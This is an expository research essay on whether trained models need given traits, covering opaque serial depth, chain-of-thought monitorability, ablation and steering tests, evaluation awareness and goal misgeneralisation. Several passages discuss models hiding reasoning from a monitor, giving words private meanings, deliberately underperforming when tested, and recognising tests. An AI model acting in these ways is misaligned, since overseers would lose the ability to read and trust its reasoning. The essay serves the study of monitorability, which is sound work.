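The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Longer texts raise the bound only slightly, since doubling the length adds 20 operations for the largest model.

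To prove that writing is necessary, we need an upper bound. If a task takes more than 11,662 of these operations in sequence, Gemma 3 27B can't do it without writing something down along the way. But we also have to prove that the task takes that many, and for this computer scientists mostly rely on widely believed conjectures. Under those conjectures, for example, no shallow circuit can solve the general problem of planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. The bound counts single additions and multiplications, so it doesn't mean that the model can take thousands of reasoning steps without writing.

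Other designs allow much longer hidden computations. A model might pass its internal state directly from one step of reasoning to the next instead of writing a token. After 1,000 such steps, its opaque serial depth would be about 1,000 times that of a single pass. If it could also store unreadable memories and build on them in later conversations, its size and the length of its text would no longer limit the depth.

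### A second way of measuring depth

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a different version, NLS depth. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier figure for the same model. The bound is lower mainly because their circuits allow any operation that turns two 32-bit values into one, so several operations that the earlier measure counts separately can merge into a single step. We can therefore compare models only if we use the same measure for all of them.

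The two measures also differ in what they count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement and suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. Sheffield and colleagues base it on how developers build and train the model. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to use it from material that people can understand, as long as the developers haven't added new symbols for reasoning or trained the model to use ordinary tokens as a code for its internal states.

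A developer can check these conditions before training begins, but the measure stays the same if the written reasoning becomes garbled during reinforcement learning. If NLS depth is low, long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but people may not be able to follow it.

Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available model with written reasoning that had an NLS depth above 17,000. They expect the depth of such models to grow by about 22 per cent a year if past trends continue. The reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues think its depth may be two or three times that of its predecessors, though OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that it is less than twice that of GPT-4. The cause of the change is still unclear.

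A high NLS depth doesn't always mean more hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth, largely because it repeatedly rescales groups of 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure, since this rescaling can't contain dangerous reasoning.

### Needing to write and tending to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes between the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. Thinking out loud is necessary if a model can't do the task without writing its reasoning. It is only a propensity if the model usually writes its reasoning but could do the task without it. For a given task and class of models, written reasoning is a required trait in the first case and a correlated one in the second. A reward for correct answers therefore protects written reasoning only on tasks the models can't do without it.

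Even then, the objective only requires that some information pass through the text. A model could in principle give words private meanings, or write out harmless parts of its reasoning and do the rest internally. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that the text is likely to be understandable because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. So the objective may require a model to write down intermediate results, but writing reasoning that people can follow is only correlated with the objective.

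To tell whether a model needs written reasoning or only uses it from habit, we have to measure what the model can do without it. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model told to answer at once may perform below its ability, possibly on purpose. They raise this problem about recent work by Gould and colleagues, who estimated the length of tasks that leading models can complete without written reasoning. Training a model to answer at once could solve the problem, but might also teach it abilities it didn't have before.

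Researchers have also trained models to do the work of several written steps in a single pass. This training doesn't make the network deeper, so it can't remove the need for writing on a long enough task. But it means that a model that fails without writing may need it only because of how it was trained, and the same network with different weights might succeed.

Other experiments start with tasks that a model does well only when it reasons in writing, then try to get it to do them without alerting a monitor that reads the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that models struggled to do this in two sets of tests, which suggests that their written reasoning was useful and hard to disguise. But the tests changed only the prompts, and the researchers expect that training a model to hide its reasoning would eventually work.

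### Habits that have to be there before training

Training may fail to find a policy even when the network has enough memory and depth to carry it out. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model sometimes shows it in a successful reply. Suppose a useful habit appears in 1 reply in 100,000, and training samples 10,000 replies. The habit has about a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in those samples, in which case training cannot strengthen it.

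*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60 per cent and Llama at about 30.

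Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and went back after mistakes much more often than Llama. It also set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often. To test whether these habits explained the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained copies of Llama on worked examples that contained them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. These copies did as well as Qwen or better.

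Several controls help to rule out other explanations:

- Examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at about 30 to 35 per cent. Longer replies alone were therefore not enough.
- Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so Llama didn't need to see correct solutions.
- Extra training on mathematical web pages rich in these habits also brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Similar pages with few signs of them brought little improvement.

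This is good evidence that the starting habits caused the improvement, but weaker evidence that they were necessary. Every set of worked examples with useful habits included going back after mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether checking alone would have been enough. The researchers also trained for only 250 steps, on one puzzle. Longer training or a different way of encouraging exploration might have produced the habits in Llama without any examples.

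The results support a narrower claim about the policies that this training method reached from Llama. Those that started with the habits scored about 30 percentage points higher than those that didn't. This gap depends on the starting model and the training method as well as the puzzle.

When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and going back but weakened the other two. Yet each of those two survived when the examples combined it only with going back. Some of these habits may serve the same purpose. If so, the puzzle might require one of them without requiring any particular one.

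### Needed to learn the policy but not to carry it out

Suppose the courier can take two routes, one of which earns £10 a day more than the other, and can find out which only by trying both. A courier who picks one at random and keeps to it earns on average £5 a day more than on the worse route, or £500 more over 100 days. One who tries each for a day and then keeps to the better route earns £990 more than on the worse route over the same period.

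If the objective covers all 100 days and the courier starts without knowing the routes, the objective requires the courier to try both. If it covers only the days after the courier has found the better route, the best policy never takes the worse one, even though the courier had to try both to learn that policy.

Something similar may have happened to Qwen. In the middle of training, it checked its work in words, for example by writing that a product was too high. Later it tried one solution after another, without comment, until it found the right one. Checking in words may have helped it learn a method that no longer needed those words. But Gandhi and colleagues didn't train Qwen with only this habit removed, so we don't know whether it could have learned the method without first checking in words.

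*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) tested a related habit more directly. It trained small versions of Llama to mark points in a Countdown solution where they should go back. These models did considerably better than models with ordinary training on solutions, even when they weren't allowed to go back during testing. The paper suggests that learning when to go back also taught them to judge how promising a partial solution was. Allowing them to go back once improved their results further, so the best policy found still included going back.

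A trait that is necessary under one training method may be unnecessary under another. The courier could ask a colleague which route is better and never try the worse one. Language models can also learn from others through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. Sheffield and colleagues warn that distillation might teach a model with a low opaque serial depth skills that it couldn't have discovered by itself. Anyone claiming that a trait is necessary for learning therefore has to specify where the learner starts, how it learns and what help it can get.

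## Ablating or steering away the trait in a trained model

A trained model may depend on a trait even if another policy could do without it. To test for this dependence, researchers remove the trait from the model without training it further and measure how much worse it performs.

### The experiment step by step

The experiment has five steps:

1. Find where the model represents the trait.
2. Remove or subtract that representation while the model is running.
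3. Confirm that the trait is gone.
4. Measure performance on the objective.
5. Repeat the removal and the measurement with random directions of equal size, and compare.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) find a trait's direction by taking a difference in means. They prompt the model to show the trait in some replies and stay neutral in others, average the activations over each group, and subtract the neutral average from the trait average.

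Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and averages (5, 2) in flattering replies and (1, 2) in neutral ones. The direction is the difference, (4, 0). Subtracting it turns (5, 2) into (1, 2). But steering subtracts the same amount from every activation, so it also turns a neutral (1, 2) into (−3, 2), which the model may never produce without steering. Ablating the direction instead sets the first number to a fixed value, whatever it was before.

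Failing to find a direction for a trait doesn't show that the model has none. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, looked for directions for 53 traits in two open models and tested whether adding each direction strengthened the trait. The standard method gave no usable direction for one trait in Qwen3-8B and six in gpt-oss-20b. For one of those six, a direction from a further-trained copy of the model worked in the original.

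The random directions in the last step test whether any push of the same size would have had the same effect. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) makes them by drawing each number from a normal distribution and scaling the result to the right length. In a space with d dimensions, such a direction typically has an overlap of about 1/√d with the trait's direction, where 1 means identical. With 2,500 dimensions the overlap is about 0.02, and the paper gives the same figure for Qwen3-4B. Steering with random directions didn't clearly change how often the model declined to answer, so the size of the push couldn't explain the effect of the real direction, though this control used only one run.

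### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else, and the result can depend on the replacement. Suppose a help-desk program gets ambiguous and clear requests equally often, and one of its components outputs 12 for ambiguous requests and 10 for clear ones.

- Zero ablation replaces the output with 0. The rest of the program has never received such a value, and may respond as if every request were extremely clear.
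- Mean ablation replaces the output with the average, 11. This contains no information about the request, but it is also a value that the component never produces.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output for another request, chosen at random. The replacement is always a natural value, 10 or 12, but half the time it happens to be the right one.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) consider resample ablation the most principled of these methods because every replacement is an activation the model produces naturally. They averaged the effects of replacements from 15 other prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

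Zero ablation can make a useful component look harmful. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied an attention head, one of several units that make up an attention layer. Replacing the head's output with zeros sometimes raised the score of the correct next word, although the head had been adding to that score.

### Redirecting the plans of a Sokoban agent

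Proofs that capable agents contain a world model don't show whether the agents plan with it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates this in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent's designers had not built in a model of the game or a planning procedure.

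The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. They were far more accurate than similar probes given only the board. Together, their predictions traced routes for the agent and the boxes.

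To test whether the agent followed these routes, the researchers made 200 levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short path, which it normally took, or a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short path, and the direction for moving onto the first square of the long path. In another 200 levels, they did the same for the route of a box. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

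| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions were roughly the same size as the real ones. Across five sets, their success rates for the agent's route had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so a single set could easily have given a misleading comparison. Using many random directions and reporting the spread is safer.

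These results are strong evidence that the agent acts on its internal plans. But the researchers replaced one plan with another rather than removing planning, so we don't know how many levels the agent could solve without planning.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers simultaneously, along a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. They then asked the model whether each of 500 conversations was a test.

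| Condition | Tests that the model called tests | Real conversations that it called tests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 78.7% | 67.1% |
| Steering away from "test" | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| Random vector at the same strength | 84.9% | 78.6% |

Steering made the model less likely to call anything a test and roughly halved the difference between the two columns, from about 12 percentage points to 5.5. But the random vector reduced the difference to about 6 points, so much of the lost ability to tell the conversations apart may result from any disturbance to the model. The control was more convincing in the opposite direction, where steering towards "test" reduced the difference to 2.4 points while a random vector left it at 13.5.

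Nayan and colleagues also measured what steering did to other skills:

| Test | No steering | Away from "test" | Towards "test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1,319 school mathematics problems | 84.8% | 82.9% | 81.8% |
| MMLU, 500 multiple-choice knowledge questions | 61.4% | 59.8% | 60.2% |

Suppressing evaluation awareness lowered the MMLU score by eight questions. Strengthening it also lowered the scores on both tests, which suggests that steering damages the model generally rather than that the tests require evaluation awareness. Steering with random vectors could have helped check this, but the study reports no such results for these two tests.

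### Suppressing a persona

Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including sycophantic, humorous and malicious ones. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the persona and for how coherent it was.

Suppressing a persona too strongly made the replies less coherent, and strengthening one made coherence collapse sooner and more steeply. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5 per cent for every persona except the one that makes up facts, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. A developer who measured only MMLU would have concluded that the steering did almost no harm.

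The loss of coherence also depended on where the researchers intervened. They had been changing the residual stream, the running total of every layer's output, which contains much besides the persona. In each model they found three attention heads in a single layer that largely controlled the persona. Steering only those heads changed the persona with much less loss of coherence. Much of the original loss therefore came from the method and isn't evidence that the model needs the persona to write clearly.

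### Blocking the word "wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" before checking a step. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) made such words almost impossible for a model to generate. On the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, the accuracy of one model, QwQ-32B, rose from 91.3 to 95.5 per cent, and its reasoning became 30 per cent shorter. On the harder AIME 2024, its accuracy fell from 73.3 to 71.3 per cent, and its reasoning became 16 per cent shorter.

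Other models depended on the words more. On AIME 2025, smaller Qwen3 models that had learned from the outputs of other models lost more than 12 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B, which had learned through reinforcement learning, lost about 2. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method. But the smaller models had 4 to 14 billion parameters rather than 32 billion, so size may also matter.

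Blocking the words didn't stop the models from reflecting. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected an invalid solution and checked its final answer. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, examined this more systematically and added controls that blocked ordinary words. Their results for a model with 7 billion parameters were:

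| Words blocked | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| Reflection words | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |
| Random words | 61.5% | 39.0% | 20.1% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary words of similar frequency | 64.9% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 88.4% |

Blocking reflection words lowered accuracy only on GSM8K, and blocking ordinary words lowered it more. On GSM8K, almost all the replies that had contained reflection still contained it when the researchers blocked the words, according to a language model that classified the replies.

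Asking the model to avoid the words stopped most of the visible reflection on GSM8K, and accuracy fell to 87.7 per cent. But accuracy was 87.6 per cent when the researchers put random words in the instruction instead, so the drop may have come from the instruction itself.

Yu and colleagues limited each reply to 4,096 tokens, compared with 32,768 in Wang and colleagues' main tests. Under a tight limit, a model that checks less is more likely to finish. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also used a 4,096-token limit and steered a model away from reflection. Reflection words fell from 39.1 to 10.7 per reply, and accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 60.8 to 78.4 per cent. The gain may not hold under a higher limit, because the limit is part of the objective.

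In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), discouraging these words shortened replies by about 1,000 tokens and hardly changed accuracy. The share of failures that the paper attributes to excessive reflection or cut-off replies fell from 86 to 37 per cent. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) blocked "wait" only when the model gave it a low probability, which mainly targets checks that confirm what the model has already worked out. Replies became shorter and performance held up. This suggests that models can do without many of these redundant checks, but doesn't show whether they need the other checks.

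We can also add the trait to see whether performance improves. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards longer thinking until it used 12.4 reflection words per reply, about as many as it used after reinforcement learning. Steering raised its accuracy on AIME problems from 19 to 29 per cent, but the model trained with reinforcement learning reached 43 per cent. The number of reflection words is therefore a poor measure of whatever made the trained model better.

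### Losses with other causes

Random directions help detect general damage, but they can miss damage to a skill that shares part of the trait's representation. Suppose a trait's direction has an overlap of 0.6 with a direction the model uses for arithmetic. Subtracting 10 units of the trait also subtracts 6 units along the arithmetic direction. A random direction with an overlap of 0.02 would subtract only 0.2, so the drop in arithmetic performance would look specific to the trait even if the trait contributed nothing to arithmetic.

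*Reflection Steering* (2026) suggests that reflection and useful reasoning overlap in this way. Its method removes the shared part from the reflection direction and steers along the rest. This shortened reasoning by an average of 16.9 per cent across six combinations of model and task, with the best evidence that accuracy was maintained coming from mathematics. In our example, removing the overlap would leave a vector 0.8 times the original length, so the same steering strength would also remove less of the trait.

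It therefore helps to include controls that disturb something the model uses. Yu and colleagues' ordinary words served this purpose, since the model used them about as often as the reflection words. For steering, researchers could use the direction of an unrelated trait at the same strength. They should also test several strengths, because weak steering may remove the trait without causing general damage.

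### Traits that survive the removal

If performance doesn't fall after the intervention, the trait may still be there. Nayan and colleagues gave gemma2-9B-Instruct a task where it had to tell tests from ordinary use. When they reworded the prompts, its accuracy fell from 57.5 to as low as 33.8 per cent, but a probe trained on the original prompts could still separate the two almost perfectly from the model's activations. Someone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the model no longer distinguished tests from ordinary use.

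We can check whether a behavioural trait has been removed by counting how often the behaviour still occurs. For an internal trait, we also need to check the activations, ideally with a new probe trained after the removal, because the model may represent the same information in another direction. Even if this probe finds nothing, it may be too simple to detect what remains.

Removing one component may also have little effect because others compensate. McGrath and colleagues tested the language model Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete played, and measured how much each layer directly raised the logit, or raw score, of the model's preferred next word. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. Some later layers that normally lowered the preferred word's score also lowered it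 less.

In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. A layer that contributed 1 point would therefore seem to contribute only about 0.3. The researchers trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network, so practice with missing parts could not explain the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text and found that the rest of the model compensated. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the ablated head's contribution, so the correct word's score rose after the ablation.

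Part of the compensation arises because a model divides its activations by their overall size before computing its logits. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5, but if it also makes the activations smaller, the division might scale everything up by 2 per cent. The final logit would then be 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of the compensation, and conclude that the whole effect is unlikely to have a single explanation.

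### Compensation as a fixed coefficient

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that there is a single explanation after all. In their view, some components already push against others in the intact model and push less when the signal they oppose weakens, so nothing switches on in response to the damage.

They tested this in four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried much of the signal. Giving these neurons the values they had for the opposite kind of statement reduced the score difference between the right and wrong verdicts by 53 to 57 per cent. The researchers then varied the strength of the signal, which they call the dose. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They propose that a later component's contribution to the right verdict is

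contribution = fixed part + coefficient × dose.

Suppose the fixed part is 1 and the coefficient is −3. In the intact model, the component lowers the score difference by 2. When the dose falls to 0, the component raises it by 1. An ordinary ablation would make it look as if the component had started to compensate, although its coefficient never changed.

Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a coefficient reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. The researchers fitted a line for each component at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested the line at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9 per cent of the component's range. A component that switched on only after damage would probably have stayed level at first and then risen.

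Their scale also shows why different ablations can disagree. If m is the midpoint between a component's values for two opposite prompts, v is the value we impose, and Δ is its value for the opposite prompt minus its value for the current one, then

dose = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ.

In the help desk, the values are 12 for ambiguous requests and 10 for clear ones, so m is 11. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 for both. Zero ablation gives a dose of −11 for an ambiguous request and 11 for a clear one. We meant to remove the signal, but zero ablation greatly strengthens it on clear requests.

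The evidence for this account comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule. The straight line holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Measuring performance at several doses is useful even if the account doesn't apply more widely, because a single ablation can't distinguish an unimportant component from one whose loss other components compensate for.

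### What the result implies about the objective

Like scrambling an input, even a perfect ablation shows only how much one trained model relies on something. For example, the help desk's necessity gap for asking is 0.15 when a question subtracts 0.2. But if we block an optimal program's questions, its reward might fall by 0.20, from 0.90 to 0.70, because it never learned to guess well. That loss would be the same if the policy class included programs that look up the right order, although the gap would then be zero.

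A small loss can tell us more about the objective. If the trait is really gone and the altered model belongs to the policy class, that model is itself a trait-free policy. This gives an upper limit:

necessity gap ≤ the original model's shortfall from the best reward + the loss caused by the ablation.

For example, if a model is within 0.02 of the best reward and loses 0.01 after the ablation, the necessity gap is at most 0.03. A large loss doesn't set a lower limit on the gap, because a different policy without the trait might do much better. The small Qwen3 models that lost more than 12 points without "wait" might learn to check their work using different words, but we would have to train them without "wait" to find out.

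## Environments in which the trait and success come apart

Besides altering a trained model through ablation or steering, researchers can keep the model fixed and change its tasks so that showing the trait and succeeding no longer go together. To do this, they need some idea of why the two went together originally.

### Finding the link

Suppose the help desk has records for 80 per cent of its customers. Each record contains the customer's name and past orders, and the orders always show what an ambiguous request means. The program never asks questions. When it finds a record, it greets the customer by name and answers correctly, scoring 1. When it finds none, it leaves out the name and guesses if the request is ambiguous, scoring 0.75 on average. The difference comes from the records, but greeting customers by name appears to raise the score because the program does it only when it has a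 record.

The link could arise because the record supplies both the name and the orders. It could also arise because regular customers, who are more likely to have a record, send easier requests. Or the greeting could help directly, because a customer who sees the wrong name may point out that the program has opened the wrong account.

We can test the first explanation by hiding the names and the orders in the record separately. If we hide only the names, the greetings stop and the overall average stays at 0.95. If we hide only the orders, the greetings continue but the average falls to 0.75. The program therefore needs the orders to maintain its average, and the greeting is a by-product of opening the record.

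### Four kinds of situation

Difficulty can also create a misleading link, so it has to vary separately from the usefulness of the trait. Suppose another help desk can ask questions, and in training every ambiguous request was about a refund, which is hard to calculate, while every clear request was about a delivery date. A program that asks when a request is ambiguous would then behave exactly like one that asks when a request is hard. We need four kinds of request to tell them apart:

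| | Easy to answer | Hard to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking is useful (two open orders) | "When will my order arrive?" | "How much will my refund be?" |
| Asking is useless (one open order) | "When will my order arrive?" | "How much will my refund be?" |

Training covered only the top right and bottom left. Only the first program asks in the top left, and only the second asks in the bottom right.

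*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) deliberately creates a false link between mentioning ambience and being positive. Its training data contained positive restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience and negative ones that didn't, but not the other two combinations. The 4,279 test cases broke this pattern, so a model that judged reviews by whether they mentioned ambience would get them wrong.

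*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the trait of holding back with 263 pairs of tasks for language models that use software tools. The model should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data, so the model should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, a file's details may date an approved policy draft to 2024 while the official register gives 2025.

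A model passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. A model that acts at random with probability p passes p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is at most 25 per cent. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent, and 13 passed fewer than half.

These pairs vary whether holding back is useful, but not how hard the task is. To account for difficulty, Liu and colleagues also counted how often a model correctly held back when it could do the ordinary version of the task. They found that knowing when to hold back was largely independent of skill at the tasks.

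### Testing an old model or training a new one

Testing a trained model in the new environment shows what that model has learned. Training a new model there shows which policy the training method produces when the trait no longer accompanies success. An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) did both.

In one experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when a monster caught it. Shields destroyed monsters but earned no reward. Monsters were almost always present during the 25-step training episodes, so collecting shields was nearly always useful. In 200-step episodes, this agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included situations without monsters, behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes.

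The first result shows that the original agent had learned to seek shields even when they were useless. The second shows that the same kind of training can produce an agent that mostly stops seeking shields once the monsters are gone.

Shah and colleagues also tested a habit of asking questions. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknown values, which the model had to ask for, so the examples never showed a case in which asking was useless. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but it asked "What's 6?" when it had to evaluate 6 + 2.

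### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. Training rewarded the agent only for reaching a coin, but the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

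*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in that environment. The original CoinRun levels were ambiguous between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't seeking it, but didn't show whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues therefore made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

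An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so testing whether an agent seeks the coin requires comparing its success rate with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

New agents became much better at pursuing the coin when it was moved in just 2 per cent of training levels, even though ignoring it would have lost them little reward. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it by accident in about 55 per cent of those levels, it would lose only about 0.02 × 0.45, or 0.9 per cent, of the available reward.

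Other games need more altered levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner instead of the cheese, unless about 10 per cent of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the cheese from the dish in about 1 per cent of levels was enough to stop the mice from going to the dish instead.

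They also prove that rare altered levels may not rule out a policy that always pursues the wrong goal. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the altered levels make up no more than the tolerance, some such policy is still near-optimal. With 1 per cent altered levels, it loses at most 0.01 on average. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

One remedy is to train more often on levels where the current policy has high regret. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it would see more of those levels. In the corner maze, every such method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested worked when only 1 per cent of levels were altered. But in a game of collecting keys and opening chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

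### Accidental links in language-model training

Language models learn links that their developers never intended. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all the data they used to turn it into an assistant. In one of its mathematics datasets, 23 per cent of the questions contained LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, and 65 per cent of the answers used SymPy, a Python library.

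Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning. Tülu 3 then used SymPy 50 per cent more often, and its accuracy fell. The model can't run SymPy, so it sometimes makes up the results. This behaviour persisted through later reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

In another test, the researchers rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for short answers. The new wording might also have made the questions harder, so they used a second model, Qwen2-7B, as a control. Tülu 3's replies became 70 per cent shorter on average, and its accuracy dropped by 14 per cent. Qwen2-7B's results hardly changed, which suggests that the new wording hadn't made the questions much harder.

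Murray and colleagues also retrained the model to see whether they could remove an unwanted trait. In about 250 of Tülu 3's training examples, the response rejected a false claim in a question such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model had also learned to reject true claims in similar questions, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It did this less often when they removed some of those examples or added ones in which the response accepted a true claim. Every retrained version still rejected more than 90 per cent of false claims, so a model can learn to reject false claims without often rejecting true ones. These versions didn't go through the full reinforcement learning that normally follows, and that training might change how strongly the trait appears.

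Testing only the finished model can't show which stage of training produced a trait. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. When given a choice between two objects, across 276 pairs, the agents still tended to favour features of the first training object, even those the second didn't share.

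The agents' choices were mostly consistent. A simple score for each object correctly predicted, in 89.73 per cent of new comparisons, which of two objects an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. But in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. So neither preference reliably predicts what another agent will learn.

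### Exploration without a reward for exploring

Exploration means choosing an action for what it will reveal. Designers often give agents a bonus for exploring, but *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) found that agents could learn to explore without one.

In their simplest task, an agent repeatedly chooses one of three slot machines with different, unknown chances of paying out. The same machines stay in place for 30 rounds on average, so trying them early helps the agent choose better later. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and knowing the best machine from the start scores 1, the agent scored 0.704 and Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, scored 0.614.

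Rentschler and Roberts then removed three conditions one at a time. They did the same in a grid world where the agent had to find a goal without falling into holes.

| Condition removed | Score with slot machines | Score in the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Repeated tasks | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Most of the agent's memory | −0.052 | −0.001 |
| Credit for rewards in later rounds | No appreciable drop | 0.408 |

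These changes test different things. Without repeated tasks, the agent gets new slot machines every round and can never use what it learned from the old ones. No policy can then beat random choice on average, so a score near zero is the best possible. Such a score shows only that exploring no longer helps, not that the agent has become worse at it.

Reducing an agent's memory shrinks the set of policies it can carry out but leaves the reward and the tasks unchanged. If the agent can't remember which machine paid out, trying a machine doesn't help it choose later.

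Removing credit for later rounds changes the objective to maximising only the current payout. Exploring doesn't help with that, yet the agent's choices were still varied at first and became more predictable with experience. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that when the agent has little evidence, its estimates of the payouts vary almost at random, which has much the same effect as Thompson sampling. They haven't established this mechanism, but the result shows that an agent can seem to explore even when its objective doesn't require it. In the grid world, where finding the goal takes many steps, credit for later rounds helped.

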